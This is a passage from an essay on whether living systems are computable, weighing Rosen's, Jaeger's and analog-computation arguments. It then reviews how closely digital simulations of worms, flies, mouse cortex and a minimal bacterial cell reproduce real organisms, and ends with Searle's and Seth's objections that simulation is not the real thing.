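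Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument treats a living system as something outside time. The equations make f depend on Φ and Φ depend on f at the same time, which looks paradoxical. The paradox disappears if one unrolls the circle in time, as López-Díaz and Gershenson did with their circle of constraints. In a simple example from Abramsky and colleagues, the definition S = ⟨a, b, S⟩ refers to itself, but as an instruction it means "do a, do b, and start again", which produces a, b, a, b, and so on.

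A related puzzle is how the circle starts, since no part of it can work until the others are in place. A bacterium inherits working enzymes and ribosomes when its parent divides, so it never has to start from nothing. A programmer can likewise start a simulation with the parts already there.

### Does the computation have to finish?

In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) defend Rosen, calling the attempts to refute him inconclusive. They think the more fundamental problem is that the equations Mossio and colleagues used don't accurately represent Rosen's scheme. Even if that is right, the λ-calculus shows that a program can contain a circle in which each part defines the others. Rubin and colleagues also object that the solution relies on computations that may never finish, although they grant that computer scientists widely accept this notion of computability.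 They argue that if every computation has to finish, one would have to check in advance that all the causal loops will close, which runs into Turing's halting problem.

There seems to be no reason why a simulation of life should have to finish. The program in a pacemaker runs until somebody switches it off, and it handles each heartbeat in a finite number of steps. The halting problem shows that no single method can predict whether every possible program will stop, but that doesn't prevent anyone from running one particular program for an hour of simulated time. Rubin and colleagues themselves conclude that closure is an ongoing process rather than a result that a computation delivers, and a simulation would compute that ongoing process.

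Rosen's favourite example was enzyme folding. A cell needs folded enzymes to maintain its internal conditions, and enzymes need the right conditions to fold. Rubin and colleagues add that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, was trained on structures measured in laboratories and still doesn't match them perfectly. They are right, but AlphaFold's errors don't show that a perfect method is impossible, just as wrong weather forecasts don't show that the weather can't be computed.

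Their most useful contribution is to separate three things that people mean when they say that life isn't computable:

| Meaning | What would follow for a simulated cell |
|---|---|
| No algorithm can generate the cell's behaviour | It would go wrong, even with unlimited time and memory |
| No finite set of axioms settles every truth about the cell | It could still behave correctly |
| Computation doesn't explain what matters about the cell | It could still behave correctly |

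Only the meaning in the top row would imply that a program cannot compute living dynamics. Rosen made this claim, but his argument depends on a premise that seems to be false.

### Jaeger's three differences

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives a more recent version of the case against algorithms, aimed at the idea that AI systems could become real agents. He lists three differences between organisms and algorithms:

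1. Organisms manufacture themselves, so they have goals of their own, the most basic being to stay alive. Algorithms get their goals from people.
2. An organism has no separate hardware and software. Its genes specify the enzymes that read the genes. Engineers design computers to keep the two as separate as possible.
3. Organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are poorly defined and information is scarce or misleading. An algorithm lives in a "small world" of symbols and rules that somebody has already defined.

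The contrast about self-manufacture repeats the self-production claim. It may be a reason to deny that an algorithm is an agent, but it doesn't show that an algorithm can't compute what an agent does. Jaeger accepts that programs can emulate self-producing systems and mentions the λ-calculus as one way to do it. He relies on Rosen and his successors for the further claim that every simulation must leave something out.

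The contrast about hardware and software is a fair description of how engineers build computers. But a program can keep track of the genes, the enzymes and the conditions in which they fold, and let each of them change the others. (Whether this would amount to having a cell or only to describing one is a different question.)

Jaeger's argument about large worlds is the only one that doesn't depend on Rosen. He develops it with four other researchers, including the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the philosopher Denis Walsh.

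### Can a program find out what matters?

Suppose you want to keep a door open and don't have a doorstop. You might use a brick, a shoe or a heavy book. The room contains countless other facts, such as the colour of the book and the number of its pages, and you ignore nearly all of them without considering them. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, call this ability relevance realization and attribute it to every organism, including bacteria. They argue that no algorithm could fully reproduce it:

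1. Nobody can list in advance all the features of the world that might matter in some situation.
2. The features that do matter have nothing in common that a general rule could pick out.
3. An algorithm could search for the relevant features, but it would first need to know where to search. That is another problem about relevance, which would need another search, and so on.
4. Organisms solve the problem anyway.
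5. So what they do can't be entirely algorithmic.

They call this an incompleteness argument, like Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. They accept that a program can partly imitate relevance realization.

The first two steps are plausible. The regress is weaker because it assumes that a program can deal with relevance only by searching a list of options that somebody has defined. A bacterium responds to whatever binds to its receptors, without searching a list. It has receptors for some chemicals and not others because its ancestors did well with them. Jaeger and colleagues similarly call its swimming an evolved automatism with "very little flexibility". The regress stops at a mechanism that simply responds, and it would stop in the same place if a program computed the same chemistry.

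Likewise, a programmer who simulates a room doesn't have to specify that a brick can serve as a doorstop. If the program models weight and friction correctly, the brick will hold the door open, and so will thousands of other objects the programmer never thought of. A fixed set of low-level rules can therefore produce uses that nobody listed. The comparison with Gödel doesn't change this, because his theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove, not whether a program can reproduce every physical process.

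Jaeger's examples of what algorithms can't do are also out of date. In 2023 he listed common sense and dealing with ambiguity, and saw no realistic prospect of progress. Language models now cope with vague requests that nobody prepared them for. He could reply that this is still mimicry, but that would be a claim about whether the ability is genuine, not about whether a program can produce the behaviour.

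Jaeger and colleagues could instead say that the low-level rules themselves cannot be formally described, because no set of symbols captures everything in the world. Their premise would then be about physics. They do remark that physical processes don't generally seem to be discrete or deterministic in the way that algorithms are, but they choose not to pursue this point, which is where the argument from real numbers starts.

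### Weights with infinitely many digits

A real number such as π has infinitely many decimal places. A short program can produce as many digits of π as anyone wants, so π is computable. But most real numbers aren't, because there are infinitely more real numbers than programs. If the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane is a real number, its digits almost certainly form a sequence that no program could generate. A brain might therefore use information that no computer has.

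Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag made this idea precise in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994). They studied networks with a fixed number of units. At each tick of a clock, every unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the sum becomes its new activity, except that anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. What such networks can do depends on the weights:

| Weights | What the networks can do |
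|---|---|
| Whole numbers | What a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| Fractions | What a Turing machine can do |
| Any real numbers | Answer any well-defined yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, given enough time |

The network gets this extra power by storing the answers in a weight. Write a number w between 0 and 1 in base 4, using only the digits 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Let σ stand for the rule that cuts off values below 0 and above 1. The network can read the first digit and then remove it:

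a = σ(4w − 2)

new w = σ(4w − 2a − 1)

If the first digit is 3, a is 1, and if it is 1, a is 0. The second line shifts the remaining digits one place to the left, so the next answer is ready to read. Now let the nth digit of w record whether the nth program eventually stops. This number exists mathematically, and a network with w as a weight could solve the halting problem by counting to the digit for a given program.

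The mathematician Martin Davis objected in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that the network gives uncomputable answers only because it started with an uncomputable number. Evolution couldn't have put the answers there by trial and error unless there was some other way to tell which ones were right.

Even if we accept its assumptions, the result gives little support to the continuity claim, because these networks have continuous values but change in discrete steps. The recordings from neurons suggested that if living things have a kind of continuity that computers lack, it is more likely to be in time than in values.

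### What noise does to the extra digits

The method for reading w multiplies any error by four at each step. If w is off by one part in a million, the error is as large as the signal after ten steps, because 4¹⁰ is about 1,050,000. The network can then read only about ten answers. A more careful encoding might save a few more digits, but not infinitely many.

Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved a general result of this kind in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1998). In plain terms, it says:

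- Take an analogue system of fixed size that works in steps and whose activity stays within limits.
- Add noise at every step. It can be as weak as you like, provided that it spreads the system's state over a small range in a reasonably smooth way.
- Suppose the system can still answer some yes-or-no question about its inputs, with a chance of error that always stays below a fixed figure of less than one half.
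- Then a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can answer the same question.

A machine with a fixed number of states is weaker than a Turing machine, so noise removes more than the advantage over Turing machines. (Every actual laptop is also such a machine, since its memory is finite.) In 1999 Maass and Sontag showed that the bell-shaped noise common in nature weakens a network further, so that it can't reliably remember forever whether the first symbol it received was a 1. A theorem therefore supports Chalmers's remark that noise would swamp a quantity's tenth decimal place, at least for systems that work in steps.

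The theorem doesn't cover a system that can keep adding to its memory, such as a person with a supply of paper. But the paper would only give that person the computing power of a Turing machine.

For signals in continuous time, Claude Shannon's 1948 formula sets a similar limit. If a signal contains frequencies up to W cycles a second, and S/N is the ratio of its power to the power of the noise, the most information that it can carry reliably is:

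C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

Suppose a nerve cell's voltage varies at up to 1,000 cycles a second, with typical changes of 10 millivolts and noise of 0.1 millivolts. Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 10,000, and the signal can carry about 13,300 bits a second. Making the noise ten times weaker raises this only to about 19,900. If all of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain carried such a signal, the total would be about 10¹⁵ bits a second, which is enormous but finite. The voltage may have infinitely many further digits, but no other part of the brain could reliably respond to them.

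Noise could also be useful in itself. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands treat radioactive decay as evidence that some physical events aren't computable, because no program can predict them. But a computer with a Geiger counter attached can use the same randomness. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed in 1956 that giving a Turing machine a fair coin to toss doesn't let it reliably solve any problem it couldn't solve before. A program with random numbers could therefore match an organism that makes use of chance. Its choices on a given day would differ from the organism's, as the organism's own choices would if it could live the day again.

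Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands discuss a physical case from robotics. Garvie and colleagues used artificial evolution to design robot controllers directly on a chip of adjustable transistors. The controllers worked, but they performed worse when the researchers moved them to another chip or another part of the same chip. Programs based on a detailed analysis of the circuits did not reproduce their behaviour. The controllers apparently relied on stray electrical effects, possibly at the level of molecules, that were specific to the particular silicon they evolved on.

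This is good evidence that fine physical detail can matter, which should worry anyone who expects to copy a brain from its wiring diagram. But it shows only that the programs left out something the circuits were using. A program that included the stray effects might well have worked. The circuits also controlled their robots despite ordinary electrical noise, so they can't have depended on unlimited precision.

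### Smooth equations as computers

Noise aside, one might still suspect that smooth change can do things that step-by-step calculation can't. Olivier Bournez, Daniel Graça and Amaury Pouly compared the two in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations of Polynomial Length* (2017). They studied systems in which the rate of change of each quantity is a polynomial, which means that it comes from adding and multiplying the quantities. A simple example is:

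dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −x

If x starts at 0 and y starts at 1, x traces a sine wave and y a cosine wave. Bournez and colleagues proved that, with more variables, such equations can solve exactly the same problems as Turing machines, with comparable efficiency. To use the equations as a computer, one encodes the input in the starting values, lets the variables change, and reads the answer from one of them.

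Comparing efficiency was the hard part, because time is a poor measure of effort for a smooth system. Rescaling the equations can make the variables follow the same path in a thousandth of the time. Bournez and colleagues therefore measured the length of the path, which rescaling leaves unchanged. They found that Turing machines and polynomial equations can efficiently solve exactly the same problems. Here, "efficiently" means that the number of steps, or the length of the path, grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

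This is relevant to cells because the standard equations for chemical reactions are polynomials. In 2017, François Fages, Guillaume Le Guludec, Bournez and Pouly showed that a finite set of reacting chemicals could in principle carry out any computation, if their concentrations were exact real numbers. Some models of neurons also contain exponentials, but a modeller can usually replace each one with an extra variable and another polynomial equation.

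So a continuous system can be a fully general computer, and anyone who thinks that only digital machines really compute has to account for this. But the equivalence also means that smoothness alone can't support the continuity claim. As long as the numbers in the equations are computable, a Turing machine can calculate the solution to any number of decimal places. Uncomputable numbers could take the system beyond a Turing machine, as they do in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, but it would then have the same problem with noise.

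### If physics is computable

Physics is computable if, for any physical system, finite period and margin of error, some program can work out what the system will do to within that margin, or the probabilities where chance is involved. Nobody has proved that physics is computable in this sense, but no known physical process is a clear counterexample. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands say that every proposed case of undecidability in physics relies on some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision, and that nobody knows whether such infinities exist in nature.

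If the assumption is true, it covers bacteria and brains as well. A program could follow their molecules, their electric fields and the replacement of their parts all at once, so tight coupling between scales would make the program larger without making it impossible. Chaos wouldn't prevent this either. If errors grew tenfold every second, simulating 100 seconds to three decimal places would mean starting with about 103 decimal places, which is inconvenient but finite. (How large the errors are in actual simulations is a practical matter.)

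A cell might be computable in principle but too complex for anyone ever to compute exactly. A general description of 300 quantum particles with two states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This would limit what engineers can do, but it wouldn't mean that living things do anything a program cannot compute.

To overturn this conclusion, someone would first have to find an uncomputable physical process that survives noise. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards came close in 1981 with a mathematical example, a wave that starts in a computable state and obeys the ordinary wave equation, but whose later state isn't computable. In 2002 Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed that the effect disappears when one measures the wave in a more physically realistic way. The physicist Roger Penrose went further in *Shadows of the Mind*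 (1994), arguing that an undiscovered, uncomputable process connected with gravity operates inside neurons. There is no good evidence for this process, but it is the right kind of proposal because Penrose specifies where known physics would have to be wrong.

The second discovery would be that cells use the process to control what they do. The evidence would have to come from a well-tested physical theory that implies the process is uncomputable, together with experiments in which blocking the process changes how the organism acts. Watching the cells wouldn't be enough, because any finite record of behaviour could have come from a program with that record stored in it.

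## How closely have digital simulations reproduced living systems?

Nothing in known physics seems to stop a program from computing what a cell or a brain will do. But real computers approximate smooth changes in many small steps, each of which introduces a small error, and the models they run are simplified. The simplifications turn out to be a much bigger problem than the errors.

### How large are the errors?

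Suppose the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane is 10 millivolts (mV) above its resting level and leaks away with a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds. The equation and its exact solution are:

dV/dt = −V/τ

V(t) = 10e^(−t/10)

After 10 milliseconds, 3.679 mV are left. The simplest way to compute this is Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step Δt:

new V = V − (Δt/τ)V

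With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each step removes 1 per cent of the voltage. After 100 steps the computer gets 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 3.660 mV, which is too low by about 0.018 mV. With steps of 0.01 milliseconds it gets 3.677 mV, and the error is about ten times smaller. (Better methods get closer with fewer steps.)

Real membranes are noisier than this. In *Subthreshold Voltage Noise of Rat Neocortical Pyramidal Neurones* (2005), Gilad Jacobson and colleagues recorded from cells in slices of rat cortex. The voltage typically fluctuated by 0.19 mV when they held the cell well below its firing threshold, and by 0.54 mV when they held it closer. Even the cruder calculation's error is only about a tenth of the smaller figure. If the same neuron went through the same 10 milliseconds twice, the two results would probably differ by more than the computer's answer differs from the exact one.

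### Why no simulation can follow one brain for long

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they are as large as the signal. If an error ε grows tenfold in every period T, then after time t it is:

ε × 10^(t/T)

Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic changes a voltage of 50 mV by less than about 10⁻¹⁴ mV. If errors grew tenfold every 100 milliseconds (an illustrative figure), an error of 10⁻¹⁴ mV would reach 1 mV after 1.4 seconds. Starting with an error a thousand times smaller would delay this by only 0.3 seconds.

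Brains amplify small disturbances, though it is debatable whether they are chaotic in the strict sense. Michael London and colleagues estimated in *Sensitivity to Perturbations in Vivo Implies High Noise and Suggests Rate Coding in Cortex* (2010) that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. No simulation could therefore predict every spike in a particular brain for long.

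Not even a perfect copy of a brain could reproduce the original's spikes exactly. If someone made a perfect copy of a rat and put both animals in identical cages, random events in their ion channels would soon make their spikes differ. It would be unfair to demand more of a computer than of a perfect copy. A simulated fly should turn left about as often as a real fly in the same situation, and that frequency should change in the same way when the situation changes. A simulation of one particular animal should differ from it no more than two perfect copies of the animal would differ from each other.

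This standard is still demanding, and no simulation of a whole animal has met it.

### The worm is small but difficult

With only 302 neurons, *Caenorhabditis elegans* looks like the easiest animal to simulate, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. One of the most complete simulations is BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues described in *An Integrative Data-Driven Model Simulating C. elegans Brain, Body and Environment Interactions* (2024). It has 136 neurons with realistic branching shapes and a soft body with 96 muscles that moves through simulated fluid. Zhao and colleagues fitted the network to recorded correlations in the activity of real worm neurons. The simulated worm then approached an attractive chemical in a zigzag, as real worms do.

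The wiring diagram is a poor guide to how signals travel. In *Neural Signal Propagation Atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy, partly because neurons also release signalling molecules that act outside the synapses, which a map of synapses doesn't show.

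The worm is a small test of the claim that agency requires multi-scale dynamics. A map of its wiring alone was not enough to simulate the animal, but Randi and colleagues found the missing signals through ordinary experiments, and a modeller can add such signals to a network.

### A fly's brain on a laptop

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had more success with a far larger brain. They turned the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain into a model with 127,400 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

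dv/dt = (g − v)/20

dg/dt = −g/5

Here v is the voltage above rest, g is the input from other neurons, and time is in milliseconds. Without input, the voltage leaks away as in the example above, but with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. When v reaches 7 mV, the neuron fires and v returns to zero. After 1.8 milliseconds, the spike adds 0.275 mV to each target neuron's g for every synapse connecting the two neurons, or subtracts it if the synapses are inhibitory. With these values, a resting neuron would fire in response to a single volley only if it arrived through about 160 synapses at once. Shiu and colleagues tuned only the 0.275 mV value.

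The model is small enough to run on a laptop. It uses a program called Brian2, whose default timestep is 0.1 milliseconds.

When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis. After they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 became active in only 1 of 100 runs. They then used light to switch on each of 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not, 4 did.

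The model's predictions in this experiment were 95 per cent correct, but predicting "no" every time would have been 87 per cent correct. Shiu and colleagues report that 91 per cent of all 164 predictions they could test were right, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment. The model's more surprising predictions are better evidence. For example, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming. The model predicted that only one group would strongly activate it, and recordings from real flies confirmed this.

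The model got two cell types wrong, Phantom and Usnea. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. This probably explains the error with Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Usnea probably relies on a neuropeptide, a kind of chemical signal that the model leaves out.

### Giving the fly a body

The wiring diagram that Shiu and colleagues used stopped at the neck. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, drew wide attention with a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, grooms itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which may be too slow for some behaviours. A few brain neurons control speed, turning and grooming, while separate controllers, trained to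 imitate real flies, move the legs. The model's visual activity was "somewhat 'decorative'", because it had little influence on what the fly did.

The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to the body in this way. Shiu conceded that Eon's fly was not a full copy.

Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes how he and three colleagues connected the wiring diagram of a worm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked very realistically. Tuthill calls the result "biologically meaningless". In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The many fly demonstrations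 that appeared online after the map's release had a similar problem. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of those whose code he could locate didn't have a working loop from the senses to the muscles. The fly that played a video game had overlearned a single track.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training no part of their model. They took 172,433 neurons from a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the 2024 model's parameter values, and used two fixed rules to connect the network to a simulated body. Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources.

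| Version of the fly | Share of the odour sources it reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 18% |
| Without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 11% |
| A random walk at the same speed | 7% |

In another test, they recorded the leg commands from successful runs and replayed them from a slightly different starting direction, ignoring what the fly sensed. The replays reached only 2 per cent of the sources in an average arena, so the simulated fly had been responding to its surroundings as it moved, not repeating a fixed sequence of movements.

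The 95 per cent is less impressive than it looks, though. One of the fixed rules sets the fly's turn by comparing the odour on its left and right. The brain model supplies only a single number, which determines whether the fly approaches or avoids the smell, and how strongly. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body and fixed this number by hand, the fly reached every source in a simpler arena. As they acknowledge, the measured wiring got the attraction right, but the rule did the steering.

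They could also turn the attraction into avoidance by weakening one class of synapse while the fly foraged. With the wiring as measured, however, the fly "learned" even when the odour was absent. In the model, 68 per cent of the cells that should respond selectively to odours fired at once, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in real flies. The learning depended on the odour only after they cut another class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength.

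In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 neurons that control the legs, using two separate wiring maps. They then rewired the networks to find out which parts of walking depend on the exact connections. Many of the rewired networks produced a stronger rhythm than the real one, so a walking rhythm is weak evidence that a model has the right wiring. But opposing muscles alternated better with the real wiring. On a scale where 1 means perfect alternation and negative scores mean that the muscles pull together, one map scored 0.31 and the best of its 40 rewired versions scored 0.15. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing muscles, the score fell below zero.

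In November 2026, Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a simulated fly with more complete connections between its nerves and body. According to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), McGill's team linked each of 96 leg muscles to its motor neurons, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons. When the simulated fly walked left or right, some of the neurons that carry signals down from the brain were active in patterns like those in living flies. Tuthill's warning applies to this model because it uses machine learning, but matching the neural activity of living flies is harder to do by accident than producing a realistic walk.

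### Mouse cortex and human-sized networks

Simulations of mammals have become very large, but researchers have tested them much less. The most detailed one models about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses of mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, so it includes some of what happens within dendrites. GeekWire reports that one second of simulated activity took up to 32 seconds to compute, so simulating a full day could take about a month.

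The Allen Institute describes the simulated cortex as in a resting state. It has no detailed sensory input, its synapses don't learn, and it leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". So the run mainly shows that a computer can handle a network of this size and detail.

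An older, smaller model is a better test of whether the detail matters. In *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-scale Models of Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (2020), Yazan Billeh and colleagues, including Arkhipov, simulated about 230,000 neurons in two ways. One gave neurons realistic branches, and the other treated each neuron as a single point. After tuning, the two produced similar distributions of firing rates. This is evidence against the scale claim, although firing rates are a coarse measure and a finer one might have shown a difference.

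*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. The connections were based on brain scans, which show bundles of nerve fibres but not single synapses. To save memory, the program can regenerate synapses from a rule when it needs them instead of storing each one. The network therefore doesn't reproduce any particular person's wiring.

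This is the difference between a large brain simulation and whole-brain emulation, which aims to copy one particular brain closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections and building the models. Feng and colleagues' result suggests that computing power is no longer the main obstacle, at least for simple neurons. Getting the data is a much bigger obstacle. Work on the worm shows that a map of the synapses isn't enough, and nobody has such a map for a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one. An emulation would also have to keep changing as the original does, because a mouse's neurons can swap roles within weeks.

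### A cell that copies itself on a computer

None of these simulated brains makes its own parts. The most relevant simulation for the self-production claim is of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome biologists reduced to fewer than 500 genes. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) simulated its whole life cycle in three dimensions, from the copying of its DNA to cell division.

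The program treats genes switching on and molecules meeting as separate, random events. It uses smooth equations for metabolism, which involves far more molecules, and another method to move the chromosome. The simulated processes depend on one another much as they do in a cell. For example, metabolism supplies the building blocks of DNA, so a shortage slows the copying of the chromosome.

According to Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, simulating one 105-minute cell cycle took six days, about 82 times longer than the real cycle, on two graphics processors, one of which handled only the DNA. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports that the team ran 50 simulated cells. Random events in the simulation made each cell different, but their average cycle length was within two minutes of the real cell's. The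 model also matched measurements of how long the cell's RNA messages last and how many ribosomes it has.

These matches are good evidence that the model's parts fit together, but some of them aren't independent predictions. For instance, Thornburg and colleagues used microscope images to constrain how the simulated cell grows. The model also can't include functions that nobody has identified. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*, an earlier study from the same project, listed the functions of 91 of the cell's 452 protein-coding genes as unclear.

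The simulation doesn't track individual atoms, and doing so would be infeasible. Programs that track atoms usually advance by about 2 femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time, so simulating one cell cycle would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps. Even the coarser model in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, which groups atoms together, represents a version of the cell with half the real diameter and so about an eighth of the volume.

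Many processes in a cell can be treated separately for a short time. Jonathan Karr and colleagues used this in an earlier whole-cell model, which simulated the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* and was described in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (2012). They split the cell into 28 parts, ran each one separately for a second of simulated time, let them exchange results, and repeated this until the cell divided. In 79 per cent of cases, the model correctly predicted whether the cell could survive without a given gene. If every process had depended on every other from moment to moment, this method should have worked badly.

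### What the simulations leave out

| Simulation | Plasticity | Chemical signals outside synapses | Growth | Repair | Self-production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm with a body | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fly brain (Shiu and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fly with a body (Minnick and colleagues) | One class of synapse, in some runs | Only a punishment-like signal that the researchers impose | No | No | No |
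| Mouse cortex | No | No | No | No | No |
| Minimal cell | It has no synapses | Metabolism, but no sensing of its surroundings | Yes, with help from images | Partly, by making new molecules | Yes, within the simulation |

The fly models are the best test of the scale claim. They leave out branching dendrites, electric fields and the replacement of proteins, and still predict a good deal of what happens when a fly tastes sugar. Where they fail, researchers can often trace the failure to one missing feature. For example, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump had no effect on the jumping muscle in Minnick and colleagues' model, because in real flies it works partly through an electrical connection that the wiring map doesn't record. The pathway worked once they added a substitute. These results fit the view that neurons can mostly be modeled separately from other scales, with some corrections.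 But the tests involve quick, stereotyped responses. A defender of the scale claim could reasonably say that hunger, or learning over several days, depends much more on molecules.

The same model gives some support to the process claim. Two of the neurons that steer a walking fly seem to work by reducing ongoing activity in the leg circuits. Without background activity in the simulated network, there was nothing to reduce, and the neurons turned the simulated fly the wrong way. With background activity, one of them turned it the right way from either side. At least in flies, action seems to depend on ongoing activity in the nervous system as well as on its wiring.

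All the simulations advance in steps, so each one tests whether the behaviour needs smooth change. None of the failures that researchers have explained came from step size. Repeatedly halving the timestep would test the continuity claim more directly. If the simulated animal's typical behaviour stopped changing once the steps were short enough, it would be hard to argue that the behaviour needs anything smoother.

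The simulated minimal cell shows that a program can follow a network of parts that make one another, which Rosen thought no mechanism could contain. But it is a poor test of agency because even the real cell can't swim towards food. The simulated flies can find food but don't maintain themselves. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010), Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo combined self-maintenance with the search for food in a simulated bacterium whose swimming depended on how well its metabolism was doing. The bacterium moved towards whatever its metabolism could use, without a separate sensor for each chemical. However, its metabolism had only a few reactions and did not match that of any real organism.

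## Would a faithful simulation act, or only represent action?

The simulated bacterium that swims towards whatever its metabolism can use is a rough model of a cell. Even if a program simulated every detail correctly, including every enzyme, one could still say that nothing in the computer swims or eats, because the program only computes a description of something that would. If so, making a simulation more accurate won't make it act.

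### The storm in the computer

The philosopher John Searle made this objection famous in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to drench people, so he asked why anyone would expect simulated understanding to understand anything. In his best-known example, a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rule book. His answers are good, but he doesn't understand them, and Searle argued that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either.

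In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth gives the objection a biological basis. "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer", he writes, because water is part of what makes something rain. A simulation is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is enough for that thing. Seth doubts that it is enough for consciousness. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are, and they needn't be made of carbon.

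Part of his case rests on how cells maintain themselves. For example, he cites a study suggesting that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen. A simulated neuron could fire at the same moments, but it would contain no oxygen, so firing wouldn't protect it from anything, just as a simulated metabolism wouldn't keep a cell alive.

Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, but it applies fairly directly to intentional agency. If a program can't understand anything, it presumably has no beliefs or desires to act on. The usual reply is that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese. Either way, the argument doesn't affect minimal agency, because a bacterium has minimal agency without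 understanding anything.

Seth's argument is about consciousness, and he says his positive case doesn't extend to what brains do in general. That case relies on links between how the body regulates itself and how experience feels, so it isn't an argument about agency as it stands. But the point about simulated metabolism also applies to agency for anyone who thinks an agent's norms come from keeping itself going.

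Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that engineers could probably build most of the properties Seth discusses into machines, and that they have already started on some, such as continuous-time processing. Biological naturalists then have to either count those machines as alive or keep changing their criterion to some property of life that no machine has yet. Anyone who says that agency requires life faces the same choice. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid it by specifying a kind of organisation and counting anything that has it as an agent.

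### Rain, chess and the Game of Life

Some processes actually happen when a computer simulates them. Addition is one, and chess seems to be another, since a program that simulates a chess player can beat people at chess. Seth accepts this, and he takes intelligence to be about what a system does, so a good enough simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence.

Schilling and Krauss (2026), in *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, think consciousness is less like rain than like the patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules. Those patterns are the same whether a computer or someone with pencil and paper works them out. They also argue that the analogy with rain doesn't settle whether a simulation could be conscious, because anyone can measure rain from outside, but only the one having an experience has access to it.

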